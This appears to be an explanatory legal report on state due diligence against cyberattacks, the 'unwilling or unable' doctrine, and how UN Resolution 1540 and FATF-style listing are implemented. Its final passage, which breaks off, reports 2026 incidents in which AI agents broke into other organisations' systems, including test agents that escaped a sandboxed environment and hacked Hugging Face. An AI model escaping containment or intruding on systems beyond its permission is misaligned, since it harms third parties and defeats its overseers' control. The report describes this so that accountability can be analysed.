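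A host state that lacks the skill to deal with the server still has a duty, but a lighter one. Canada would not expect such a state to respond to an attack it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once it knew. The 2021 report suggests that the state consider asking other governments or private companies for help, and warns helpers not to use the opportunity for malicious activities. Even a poorly equipped government can usually telephone the hosting company and pass on the evidence. A state that does what it can has complied, even if the attack continues.

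A government cannot plead a lack of capacity indefinitely. Austria holds that due diligence includes building a minimum of official technical capacity. The Alabama arbitrators rejected inadequate domestic law as an excuse, so a host government would struggle to argue that no statute allowed it to disconnect a server. Its measures must still respect human rights, and a warning from abroad does not entitle it to search every customer of the hosting company.

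### Does a state have to watch for attacks in advance?

States and experts largely agree that the duty does not require a government to monitor all the computers on its territory. The 2021 UN report takes this position, as do Austria, the Czech Republic, New Zealand and Norway. Constant surveillance would be expensive and threaten privacy. The Tallinn experts went further and concluded that a state need not take any preventive measures, and must only stop an operation once it knows or should know about it.

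Some governments want more than this. Ireland believes that a state aware of an identifiable risk, such as a known group planning an attack, must take feasible measures to prevent it. Costa Rica expects reasonable vigilance over networks, and gives cybercrime laws and an emergency response team as examples of diligent behaviour. Norway sees no general duty to prevent attacks, but would hold a state responsible if the state should have noticed one. Norway thinks a state is more likely to meet that test when the attackers use publicly known malware that is easy to detect. New Zealand, by contrast, would require actual knowledge, so a state that had failed to look would not be responsible.

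A state's duty to stop harm usually begins only when it knows about the harm, which is often too late for the victim. The Georgetown article describes a terrorist group that attacks one country from a second, through computers in a third. Both host states may be unaware of the attack until the victim has suffered enough damage to investigate and trace it. The victim must then wait while each host checks the claim and decides which measures are feasible. The climate opinion's standard, under which states regulate and assess risks in advance, would reduce this delay, but few governments have accepted such a demanding standard for computers.

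### When the host state is "unwilling or unable"

Some states claim that a victim state may use force against attackers inside another country, without that country's consent, if its government is unwilling or unable to stop them. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force between states but preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Opinio Juris' *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's influential argument that state practice increasingly supports limited force in these circumstances. *'Unwilling or unable' test* traces the idea to the 1980s. Israel used it to justify operations abroad against the Palestine Liberation Organization, and the United States adopted a similar doctrine, but few other states supported either.

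The argument for the doctrine is that a government has to protect its people from an armed group across the border even if the neighbouring state shelters the group or has lost control of the area. The Charter's article on self-defence also does not specify that the attacker must be a state.

Critics mostly object that the victim state judges for itself whether its neighbour has failed, and that only militarily strong states can act on that judgment. The word "unable" is especially troubling for poor countries, because a lack of capacity can excuse a state under due diligence but could expose it to air strikes under this doctrine. RSIL's *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Doctrine and the View from Pakistan* reports that many states, particularly in the Global South, see the doctrine as an attempt to rewrite the law of self-defence. Brunnée and Toope's *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* concludes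 that the doctrine's mainly Western supporters have not won the consistent and widespread backing that a new customary rule would need.

The Corfu Channel case also weighs against self-help. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, a much milder act than bombing an armed group. According to UNEP's summary, the Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had failed in its duty to warn ships.

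On 9 September 2025, Israel launched air strikes on Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar. Qatar was mediating between Israel and Hamas, and it hosted Hamas's leaders as part of that role. A government could describe hosting them as sheltering terrorists or as making negotiations possible, and the doctrine provides no neutral body to decide between the two.

The claim is harder still to apply to cyberattacks, because locking a hospital's files would seldom amount to an armed attack. France reports that a majority of the Tallinn experts would allow self-defence against a large-scale cyberattack by a non-state group if the host state could not or would not stop it. France disagrees, holding that a host state's failure or inability to stop an attack does not justify force, although a breach of due diligence can justify countermeasures or a referral to the Security Council. Because countermeasures require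 a breach, a victim cannot use them against a host state that did everything it reasonably could but failed to stop the attack.

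## Resolution 1540: what it orders every state to do

Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted on 28 April 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw private attempts to obtain nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control the materials for making them. States must do this before there is any harmful activity, whereas the duty of due diligence arises only when there is one that officials know about or should know about.

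### From the Tokyo metro to the Security Council

In 1995 the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo metro. The attack proved that a private group could make and use a chemical weapon. But Ahlström's analysis for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, finds that the spread of such weapons to non-state actors was not on the international agenda until the attacks on the United States in September 2001.

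The existing weapons treaties were of limited help because states had designed them mainly to restrain one another. The 1993 treaty on chemical weapons requires its parties to pass criminal laws that bind individuals. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons has a less detailed clause of this kind, and the 1968 treaty on nuclear weapons has none.

The model for Resolution 1540 was a counter-terrorism measure, the UN Security Council's *Security Council Resolution 1373 on Threats to International Peace and Security* (2001). Adopted on 28 September 2001, it ordered all states to prevent and criminalize the financing of terrorism. The Council also set up a monitoring committee and called on states to report to it within 90 days (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution*, 2001). Until then, the Council had used its Chapter VII powers mainly against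 more or less specific threats, such as a particular war. Angola's ambassador later called Resolution 1373 an unprecedented step because it was legislation that bound every state.

In September 2003, President George W. Bush proposed a similar resolution on weapons in his *Address to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (Bush, 2003). He asked the Council to call on all members to criminalise the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, enact strict export controls and secure sensitive materials within their borders.

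The exposure of a smuggling network around the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan strengthened his case. Governments had already worried about terrorists buying weapons technology, and now they also had to worry about private dealers selling it. By April 2004, according to RFE/RL, Pakistan had admitted that Khan, the father of its nuclear weapons programme, was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya.

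The United States first negotiated the draft with the other four permanent members of the Council, which took five months by Pakistan's account. Governments outside this group complained, and six of them, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, asked for an open debate, which took place on 22 April 2004. Ahlström reports that most delegations agreed the subject was important, and that most also had reservations about the Council making general law. The Council adopted the text unanimously on 28 April.

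### The threat and the definitions

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) begins by affirming that the proliferation of these weapons and their means of delivery "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". Article 39 of the UN Charter requires this finding before the Council can use its Chapter VII powers. The finding names no country or crisis, and it covers proliferation by states as well as by private people, which makes it broader than most of the debate suggested.

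A footnote defines a non-state actor, "for the purpose of this resolution only", as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in activities that the resolution covers. Motive is irrelevant, so the definition includes a terrorist, a company that sells for profit and a chemist who makes nerve agent out of curiosity. Under piracy law, by contrast, a court must first decide whether the attackers acted for "private ends".

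Whether someone is a non-state actor also depends on the activity, not their job. A scientist at a state laboratory who sells centrifuge designs without permission is a non-state actor when he makes the sale. If his government authorised the sale, he is probably not one, so a government that secretly approved it has good reason to call it private. India's ambassador raised this danger in the open debate and insisted that states could not escape accountability by blaming private enterprise.

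The second term, "means of delivery", covers missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry these weapons. It sets no minimum range or payload, so even a small rocket can qualify. An ordinary commercial drone doesn't qualify, because nobody designed it for that purpose. Pakistan asked who would judge what a system was designed for, but the final text does not specify this.

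"Related materials" are materials, equipment and technology that someone could use to make the weapons, if "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or national control lists cover them. The footnote does not identify the treaties or arrangements. The arrangements are presumably informal groups of exporting countries, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agree among themselves on what to control. Pakistan objected that states outside these closed groups did not have to accept their lists. South Africa wanted clearly defined lists, because controls on goods with both peaceful and military uses could affect hospitals, universities and even veterinary clinics. The Council provided no lists, and paragraph 6 only calls on states to develop their own when necessary.

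### What each paragraph demands

UN members agreed in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out what the Security Council "decides", but "calls upon" introduces only a recommendation.

Paragraph 1 bars states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use the weapons. Ahlström reads this ban as covering money, goods and technology as well as the weapons, which makes it much wider than the corresponding treaty clauses.

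Paragraph 2 requires states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to develop, make, obtain, hold, move, pass on or use any of the three kinds of weapon or the systems for delivering them. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. A law against terrorists alone would be too narrow, because the paragraph mentions terrorist purposes only "in particular". In most countries only a legislature can pass such a law, so some governments complained that the Security Council was giving orders to their parliaments.

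Paragraph 3 goes beyond non-state actors and requires controls over the weapons and related materials wherever they are, including in licensed factories and laboratories. It has four parts:

- **(a) Accounting and security.** States must be able to account for these items and keep them secure during production, use, storage and transport.
- **(b) Physical protection.** They must protect the items physically, for example with guards, locks and alarms.
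- **(c) Border controls and policing.** They must detect and stop illegal trafficking and brokering, which means arranging deals between other people.
- **(d) Export controls.** They must regulate exports, re-exports and goods that pass through on their way elsewhere, along with the financing and transport of this trade. They must also check who will finally use the goods, and penalise violations.

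This is the most expensive part of the resolution, and Ahlström thinks that many developing countries could find it totally unrealistic. Due diligence requires less of states that lack capacity, but paragraph 3 makes no such allowance. Paragraph 7 recognises that some states may need assistance and invites others to offer it, but does not oblige anyone to pay.

Paragraph 4 creates the 1540 Committee, which consists of all fifteen Council members and reports to the Council on how states are carrying out the resolution. It also "calls upon" states to send the Committee a first report within six months, wording that makes reporting a request, unlike the duty to pass the laws. The Committee's original mandate was two years, but the duties in the first three paragraphs have no end date.

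Article 103 of the Charter places members' obligations under the Charter above their obligations under other treaties. The Council could have relied on this to override the weapons treaties, but paragraph 5 states that nothing in the resolution conflicts with those treaties or alters their parties' rights and obligations.

### From the Council to a chemicals dealer

The resolution depends on national statutes because it does not create a crime for which police could arrest anyone. One such statute is the Parliament of India's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction and Their Delivery Systems* (2005). India's ambassador told the Council in April 2004 that his country would not accept "externally prescribed norms or standards" on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction, and Parliament passed the Act a year later. Its preamble presents the ban as India's own policy and does not mention the Council.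 But in a letter that the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, circulated as *Communication from the Resident Representative of India* (2005), the government stated that the Act fulfilled its obligations under Resolution 1540.

The Act defines a non-state actor as "a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any country", which is nearly the Council's wording. Other provisions also closely match the resolution.

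| What the Council ordered | What the Act forbids | Prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Outlaw making, acquiring, possessing, moving and transferring the weapons (paragraph 2) | Doing any of these without the central government's authority (section 8) | Five years to life |
| Outlaw assistance to non-state actors (paragraph 2) | Transferring listed materials, equipment or technology to a non-state actor or terrorist (section 9) | Five years to life, if the person meant to aid them |
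| Outlaw financing (paragraph 2) | Financing any activity that the Act prohibits (section 12A) | Six months to five years |
| Stop illegal brokering (paragraph 3(c)) | Knowingly arranging a prohibited deal for payment (section 12) | Six months to five years |
| Control exports and goods in transit (paragraph 3(d)) | Exporting goods known to be for a weapons programme, or moving listed goods outside the rules (sections 11 and 13) | Six months to five years in most cases |

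Suppose a dealer in Mumbai sells an armed group a chemical that can be turned into a weapon. The Council's decision binds India, but it does not create an offence for which the dealer can be tried in an Indian court. Parliament created that offence in section 9. The central government then has to put the chemical on its list, and customs officers or investigators have to notice the sale. If prosecutors can prove that the dealer meant to aid the group, he faces at least five years in prison. If he acted through a company, the managers in charge are also liable unless they prove that they did not know about the offence or took proper care to prevent it. Every stage after the Council's decision depends on Indian institutions, and the process ends with a person or company that a court can punish.

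India went further than the Council required in some respects. The Act covers Indian citizens abroad and the foreign branches of Indian companies, although the resolution does not order states to legislate for conduct outside their territory. The Act also bans possessing or transferring radioactive material with the intent to use it to intimidate the public. That could cover a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactivity with ordinary explosives and is not among the weapons the Council listed.

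India was slow in other respects. The Act came into force only in November 2006, seventeen months after the government told the IAEA that the Act fulfilled India's obligations. A separate ban on financing took effect in November 2022, more than eighteen years after the Council's order.

Indian officials do use the 2005 Act. *Smuggling in India Report 2024-25* (2025), from India's revenue intelligence agency, DRI, describes how the agency seized 2,560 kg of CS, a riot-control chemical, in July 2024. A month later it seized a laser-cutting machine in transit through India because the machine could also make parts for nuclear and military equipment. DRI relied partly on the Act in both cases, but its accounts mention no arrests or convictions, and it is harder to prove what an owner intended than to confiscate a suspicious shipment.

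### What "appropriate" and "effective" leave open

The resolution repeatedly uses the words "appropriate" and "effective" but gives no test for either. France, one of the draft's supporters, said in the open debate that the Council was setting the goals and leaving penalties, regulations and practical measures to each state. Ahlström concludes that each government would essentially judge for itself whether its laws were good enough. The negotiators published no record of how they agreed on the wording, so lawyers have little to consult when they disagree about it.

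It is debatable whether Resolution 1540 even requires criminal penalties. Resolution 1373 told states to "criminalize" the funding of terrorism, and Bush had used the same verb about weapons. Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires only laws that "prohibit" the conduct, and paragraph 3(d) allows civil penalties for breaches of export controls. A government could claim that a fine for possessing nerve agent is enough, but it would struggle to call such a law effective.

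In 2006 the 1540 Committee rejected the argument that rules on accounting for dangerous chemicals are not appropriate for a small island state with no chemical industry. It called the requirement "direct and binding" for all states, since smugglers could route goods through any country without controls. But that does not settle how elaborate the island's system has to be. One inspector and a short statute might be enough, or the island might need a licensing office and scanners at its port.

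A state that copies the paragraph into national law must also enforce that law. However, the resolution provides no procedure for deciding that a state has failed to do so. The Committee reports to the Council, and only the Council could take the matter further.

This vagueness had advantages in 2004. The same text had to work for nuclear powers and for countries with a handful of customs officers. Spain defended the draft as "not intrusive" because it gave states this leeway, and a more precise text would have given the objectors more to oppose.

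### What the resolution lacks

Resolution 1540 sets no sanctions for states that ignore it. Britain, a sponsor, told the open debate that the resolution did not authorise enforcement against anyone, and that this would require a new Council decision. The resolution does not provide for inspections either, so the Committee has no power to enter a laboratory or a port and works mainly from what governments tell it. UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* mentions peer reviews, in which states examine each other's controls, but these are voluntary.

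States also have no duty to act outside their own territory, and the resolution gives them no new power to do so. The United States had wanted the Council to authorise the seizure of weapons in transit, including on the high seas, but the Council's members rejected the proposal. In 2002 a Spanish warship had stopped the So San, which was carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the missiles went on to Yemen because nobody had clear legal authority to keep them. Paragraph 10 of the resolution only calls on states to cooperate against trafficking, in ways "consistent with international law". A warship that finds a cargo of nerve agent on the high seas therefore still needs the flag state's consent or some other legal ground to seize it, whereas it needs neither to seize a pirate ship.

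Resolution 1540 does not require states to extradite or prosecute offenders. If someone builds a chemical weapon in one country and flees to another, the second country has no duty under the resolution to try him or send him back. Another treaty, such as the convention on terrorist bombings, may require it to do so, but only if it has joined that treaty.

The resolution also does not require governments to share information with one another. South Africa pointed out in the debate that no terrorist group would apply for an export licence in its own name. It would use a front company, and an official who checks the application against a list of controlled goods will not discover this without intelligence about the real buyer. South Africa considered sharing such information the key to preventing these sales.

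### Fifteen states legislating for the rest

The critics' main objection in 2004 was that the Security Council had no right to make general law. Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, complained that the Council was increasingly assuming legislative and treaty-making powers, "a function not envisaged in the Charter". India agreed with the resolution's aim and had sponsored General Assembly resolutions on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But it asked who would "monitor the monitors", and feared that the Council would upset the balance of power between itself and the Assembly.

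Pakistan, then a member of the Council, also objected that the Council was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation because the five states with a veto all kept nuclear weapons. It argued that the danger of terrorists acquiring such weapons was real but not imminent, so Chapter VII did not apply. Several governments feared that powerful states would later use a Chapter VII resolution to justify military action.

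Few supporters denied that the Council was legislating. Spain said openly that it was, and concluded that the Council should preferably act by consensus and after consulting other states. It argued that legislating was justified because existing treaties left a legal vacuum and the threat was grave. Algeria also defended the resolution as an exceptional response to an urgent gap. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought negotiations could take years. New Zealand, which was not on the Council, called the draft a "stopgap measure" and wanted work on treaties to begin at once.

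The text of the Charter favours the supporters. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to be imminent or come from a particular country. Article 41 lists measures the Council may take without using force, and in 1995 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that these were only examples. The tribunal had an interest in the answer, because the Council had created it under the same powers.

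The critics' best argument from the Charter's text is that it gives the Council only an advisory role in the general regulation of armaments. But Resolution 1540 is mostly about private access to weapons and does not limit the arsenals states may keep. Ahlström finds nothing in the Charter that puts the resolution clearly beyond the Council's powers.

States' later conduct also supports the resolution. Pakistan voted for it and, according to the United Nations record of the meeting, shared its "central objective" despite having concerns. The Council extended the Committee's mandate in 2006 and several times afterwards, most recently in Resolution 2663 of 30 November 2022, which extends it until 30 November 2032. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) records a unanimous vote. India, by then a Council member,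 voted in favour, and its delegate called full implementation "far more important" than it had been in 2004.

But only fifteen states vote on a renewal, and they decide whether to keep the Committee, not whether the Council may legislate. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), by a research group that follows the Council, also shows that agreement was harder to reach than the vote suggests. When the Council approved a shorter extension in February 2022, Russia warned against letting the Committee become a "controller or judge". In November it submitted a competing draft, which it withdrew only after Mexico, which led the negotiations, changed its own text. The vote is strong evidence that states accept this resolution, but weaker evidence that they would accept the same method on another subject.

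The supporters' promise that the resolution would be exceptional or temporary has held up less well. In 2014 the Council again ordered all states to pass criminal laws, this time against people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups. States agreed on a separate convention against nuclear terrorism in 2005, but no treaty has replaced Resolution 1540, and its duties are now more than twenty-two years old. The fear of military action has so far proved exaggerated, since the resolution itself has never authorised any. The critics may have helped prevent it, because their objections led the sponsors to give public assurances that the text did not permit force.

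## How far states have carried out Resolution 1540

By August 2025, 185 of the 193 UN member states had sent the 1540 Committee at least one report on how they carry out Resolution 1540, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, an account of a Council debate that month. But a state's only report may be many years old, and 61 states had sent just one as of 2022. Governments write these reports themselves, and the Committee has no inspectors to check them.

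### How the Committee fills in a matrix

Since 2005 the Committee has kept a table for each member state, the 1540 matrix, which breaks the resolution down into separate fields. One field might concern a ban on possessing chemical weapons, and another a system for keeping account of nuclear material. The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains how it completes the table:

1. The Group of Experts, a team of up to nine specialists who work for the Committee, reads the state's reports. It adds other official information, including what the government has told other international organisations.
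2. The experts mark each field according to the evidence they have found.
3. The Committee sends the draft to the state, which can comment and supply more information.
4. Once the state agrees with the contents, the Committee approves the matrix and, if the state consents, publishes it.

An "X" in a field means the Committee has found evidence of a relevant measure, usually a law. A question mark means the law or measure the state cited may be irrelevant or incomplete. "NA" means the field does not apply, because the state has specified in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities. The experts leave a field blank if they have too little information.

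The marks can overstate or understate what a state has done. An X does not mean that the state has fully met the obligation, so a weak statute can get the same mark as a strong one. A state with a good law may have a blank because nobody reported it. The Committee warns that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance, and it uses them mainly to work out what help a state needs.

A matrix also does not count arrests, intercepted shipments or thefts prevented. India, for example, would get the same marks for the prohibitions in its 2005 weapons Act even if customs officers had never used the Act to seize anything. A full matrix therefore shows that a state has the legal means to stop a weapons dealer, but not whether it has used them.

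### What the 2022 review found

In November 2022 the Committee published a comprehensive review, which added up the marks for all member states. It gave the recorded measures as a share of all the measures states could have taken.

| Requirement | Share of possible measures on record |
|---|---|
| Give no support to non-state actors seeking the weapons (paragraph 1) | 79% |
| Prohibit private people from making, holding or moving them (paragraph 2) | 77% |
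| Control borders and exports (paragraph 3) | 51% |
| Account for, secure and protect materials (paragraph 3) | 40% |

States had more measures on record for nuclear weapons (61%) than for chemical (58%) or biological ones (50%). The total had risen by about 6% since the previous review in 2016. That is slow progress for duties that were eighteen years old, although some apparent gaps may exist only because governments had stopped reporting.

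The bans score highest because they cost little. A parliament can outlaw nerve agents in private hands with one short statute, and many had already done so when their countries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Export controls need a list of sensitive goods, officials who can recognise them, and customs staff at every port. Securing materials requires inventories, guards and inspectors, which a government must pay for every year. According to Security Council Report's *August 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the review's own explanation was that some states lacked money, technical expertise, legal frameworks and the capacity to carry out the measures.

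Southeast Asia shows how long even the legal part can take. Only six of ASEAN's eleven members have enacted national export control laws, according to UNODA's newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026), which presents this as considerable progress over the past decade. It also reports that officials at a forum in Manila warned that licensing procedures and control lists are no longer enough to judge a system by. They gave equal weight to how well the controls work in practice, which a matrix cannot show.

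The differences between types of weapon probably have a similar cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency requires most countries to account for nuclear material, and its inspectors check the accounts. The chemical weapons treaty also has an inspectorate, but the biological weapons treaty does not. Dangerous microbes are also found in hospitals, farms and ordinary research laboratories, where they are much harder to count than fuel rods.

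A small country with no nuclear or chemical industry also has little motive to set up an expensive licensing office, since the weapons it might help to stop would probably be used elsewhere. The same free-rider problem discouraged states from trying pirates. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by an American think tank, adds that poorer governments face many overlapping demands from treaties, UN resolutions and export control groups, and struggle to decide which to meet first. The Committee's experts may not tell them directly how best to carry out the resolution, so governments tend to start with whatever they already care about or can easily get help with.

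### Why a few gaps can matter more than the average

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 90% of the 193 member states had every required law and control in place, and that all of these worked. About 19 states would still have gaps. A group that can choose where to operate would go to one of those states, whereas a group in a country chosen at random would have only a one in ten chance of being in one.

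| Share of states fully covered | States still open | Chance that a random state is open | Can a group that chooses find one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 | 10% | Yes |
| 95% | 10 | 5% | Yes |
| 99% | 2 | 1% | Yes |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | No |

Economists call this a weakest-link problem because everyone's protection depends on the worst-protected member. Even a large improvement, such as raising coverage from 90% to 99%, does not stop a group that can move freely and knows which states remain uncovered.

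The 2022 review counted measures, not fully covered states, so nobody can put the real figures into this table. If half of all possible measures are on record, half the states may have every measure and the rest none, or every state may have half the measures it needs, leaving no state fully covered.

In practice a group cannot move so freely, because it needs materials and skilled people as well as a friendly jurisdiction, and open states may not have them. If only 30 countries held a particular material, and a tenth of those were open, the group would have three places to look instead of 19. It would then have to carry the weapon to its target, perhaps through countries with good border controls. Partial coverage can therefore do a lot to hinder a plot that needs several scarce things, but much less to hinder one that needs only a rented room and common chemicals.

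There is a case for beginning with the states that hold the most dangerous materials. But the Stimson Center finds that the resolution's requirements nominally carry equal weight, and that the 1540 Committee has no systematic way to assess which gaps are riskiest. The Committee also insists that small island states comply, so a government with ten customs officers gets little guidance on where to begin.

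Legislation cannot close some gaps. In March 2026 France's delegate reminded the Security Council that Islamic State had carried out chemical attacks in Syria, as international inspectors had established. The Syrian government did not control the territory the group held, so better Syrian laws would not have stopped the attacks.

### Help for states that ask

A government that cannot meet its duties may ask the Committee for help. The Committee has no large budget of its own for this, so it passes the request to other states and international organisations in search of one that will pay or send experts. At a United Nations debate in August 2025, the Committee was reported to have dealt with 33 requests from 24 states. By then 48 states had produced voluntary national plans for carrying out the resolution.

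Most of the help is training and legal advice. In April 2026, more than forty people from nearly twenty Costa Rican ministries and other institutions worked on a national plan at a workshop in San José that Germany paid for. In February 2026, India, once a critic of the resolution, trained officials from nine Asian and African countries in export controls.

Equipment is harder to arrange. Liberia, for instance, wants better detection equipment at its international airport and the port of Monrovia. UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction* (2026), an automatic transcript of the Council's meeting on 16 March, records that the Committee had written to eleven states whose requests for help dated from before January 2022 to ask what they still needed. UNODA says competition for donors' money is getting tougher.

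The system also depends on each state having someone in its capital to answer the Committee's letters. By March 2026, 157 states had named a point of contact. A Stimson Center survey in 2020 reached 105 of the 123 officials then in the role, but only 34 replied. Many of those who did found reporting difficult and did not clearly understand their roles. The officials who did not reply were probably less engaged, though they may have been coping well.

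Governments can also ask for a peer review. Croatia and Poland held one in 2013, and officials from Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan met in Dushanbe for a joint review in August 2017. Only a handful of states have taken part, far fewer than in comparable reviews of nuclear security. Reviews are voluntary and states choose their own partners, so a government that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline to take part.

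For many years the Committee also gave states little guidance on what "appropriate" and "effective" controls are. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider writing a technical guide. The Committee approved its first one, on export controls, in 2025, and states need not follow it.

### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The Committee's experts need its approval for their proposed activities. According to Security Council Report, the Committee uses a no-objection procedure, so any one member, including the United States, Russia or China, can stop an expert from attending a conference.

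In 2025 Security Council members could not agree on who should chair their committees until 29 May. The 1540 Committee then failed to agree on a programme of work for the year. In the August debate Denmark and Slovenia complained about this, and Britain criticised "unwarranted objections" that had kept experts away from events.

The United States accused Russia of keeping the experts from events, particularly those that Western countries sponsored or that dealt with sensitive subjects such as making synthetic pathogens. It also accused China of blocking the work programme by spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade. China had argued earlier in the debate that developing countries have a right to peaceful technology and that governments should lift restrictions on it. Its delegate spoke again to reject the US charge.

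Russia replied to such complaints by pointing to the Committee's mandate. *Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Anna Evstigneeva at a Joint Briefing*, delivered to the Council in November 2025, says that the Committee may monitor how states carry out the resolution and coordinate help for those that request it. It adds that Russia would "resolutely reject" any attempt to give the Committee powers of oversight or control. On this view, the experts are the Committee's staff and have no independent role.

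Russia is right that the Council never gave the Committee power to police governments, but sending an expert to explain the resolution at a workshop is not policing, and the host has usually invited the expert. The American charge about export controls is harder to judge. Controls do sometimes keep useful equipment from poor countries, and Pakistan has made the same complaint as China for years, but this does not justify leaving the Committee without a programme of work.

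The dispute slowed the Committee, but it kept working. It took part in 26 outreach events in 2025, and in February 2026 its members agreed on a programme of work that runs to January 2027. At the March meeting the United States spoke of "positive developments", a milder tone than in August. But the Council had again failed to appoint a chair, so the American delegate, as president of the Council that month, presented the Committee's report. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the UK government was still complaining about objections to the experts' travel.

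Members also disagree about new technology. Russia told the March meeting that it was unacceptable to bring sanctions, the fight against terrorism or the development of new technologies into the Committee's work. At the same meeting, China's delegate named AI, 3D printing, gene editing and synthetic biology as sources of risk, and urged all countries to keep non-state actors from using them to spread weapons. South Korea had already asked in August whether the matrix template, which the Committee last revised in 2017, was still adequate.

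Russia has a reasonable point if it means that Resolution 1540 gives the Committee no authority over AI in general. Its argument is weaker if it wants to exclude technology that helps people make the weapons, because the resolution already covers such technology when it is on a control list. A state that controls the export of designs for a nerve-agent plant is therefore carrying out the resolution, whether the designs are on paper or come from a computer model.

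These arguments are likely to return in the next comprehensive review, which the Committee must complete by December 2027. The Committee adopted a paper on procedure in December 2025, began updating the matrices, and asked governments to send new information by the end of May 2026. Six experts would each have to cover about 32 states, or about 21 if all nine posts were filled. The review should show whether the number of recorded measures has increased since 2022, but it will still count laws and controls rather than assess their results.

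### The Financial Action Task Force: ratings and lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does much of what Russia does not want the 1540 Committee to do. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also sets standards against the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Assessors from other countries visit a state, rate its laws, and separately rate how well those laws work. Although the FATF's standards are only recommendations and Resolution 1540 is legally binding, a government has more to fear from falling short of the FATF's standards than from failing to carry out the resolution.

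The FATF publishes two lists. The "grey list" names countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to correct them under closer monitoring. The "black list" names the worst cases, and the FATF asks its members to take special precautions against them. The FATF does not fine listed countries, but banks and investors become wary of customers there because they may face penalties at home if they handle dirty money. Allen & Overy's *Key regulatory topics weekly update* (2022), a law firm's digest, mentions extra checks as one step firms might have to take in high-risk situations.

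Estimates of the cost of grey-listing vary. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was put on the grey list. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records of international bank payments and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent as many as before. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the effect of the list is hard to isolate.

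There is good evidence that listing changes laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listing made governments quicker to criminalise the financing of terrorism in the way the FATF wanted. The FATF put Pakistan on its grey list in 2018, and Pakistan spent the next four years working through the FATF's demands. It passed new laws, and in 2020 one of its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. The FATF took Pakistan off the list in October 2022. Pakistan had other reasons to act against militants, but the timing of its reforms suggests that the listing influenced them.

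Public ratings seem to speed up legislation a great deal, but enforcement less so. In 2022 the FATF reported that countries had satisfactorily adopted 76% of its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had trouble using their new laws effectively. The 1540 matrices show much the same pattern, with bans much more common than working controls.

The 1540 Committee could not easily copy the FATF. It would need the consent of all its members, including Russia, to rate any country, whereas the FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. Weapons controls also have no equivalent of the banks that act on FATF ratings, although exporters could refuse to send sensitive goods to a country with a poor rating. Such refusals would hurt poor countries most, and many of them fall short because they lack staff and money. A list also has little effect on a government that is already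 cut off from international finance. North Korea, for example, is still on the FATF's black list, although the FATF has called for countermeasures against it since 2011.

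## AI agents without owners and criminals who use AI: what has been seen

Piracy law, the Convention against Torture and Resolution 1540 all depend on some state finding a person or company to arrest, sue or fine, but with an AI agent there may be nobody to find. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and the press called the agents "rogue". That word could describe any of four situations, which a court would treat quite differently.

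| Situation | Who answers for the agent | Among the incidents disclosed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI as a tool | The criminal | Yes, many times |
| An owner loses control of an agent | The owner | Yes, at four companies and a government institute |
| Someone deliberately releases an agent to act for itself | Nobody, once it runs alone | No |
| An agent outlives or escapes its owner | Nobody | No |

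A hacker's agent and a company's runaway agent both still have a principal, so they are not ownerless, even if the police cannot find the hacker and the company cannot explain what went wrong. An agent can become ownerless in practice if the company can never switch it off again, but a company that loses control for only an afternoon is still its owner.

### What the companies disclosed

The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

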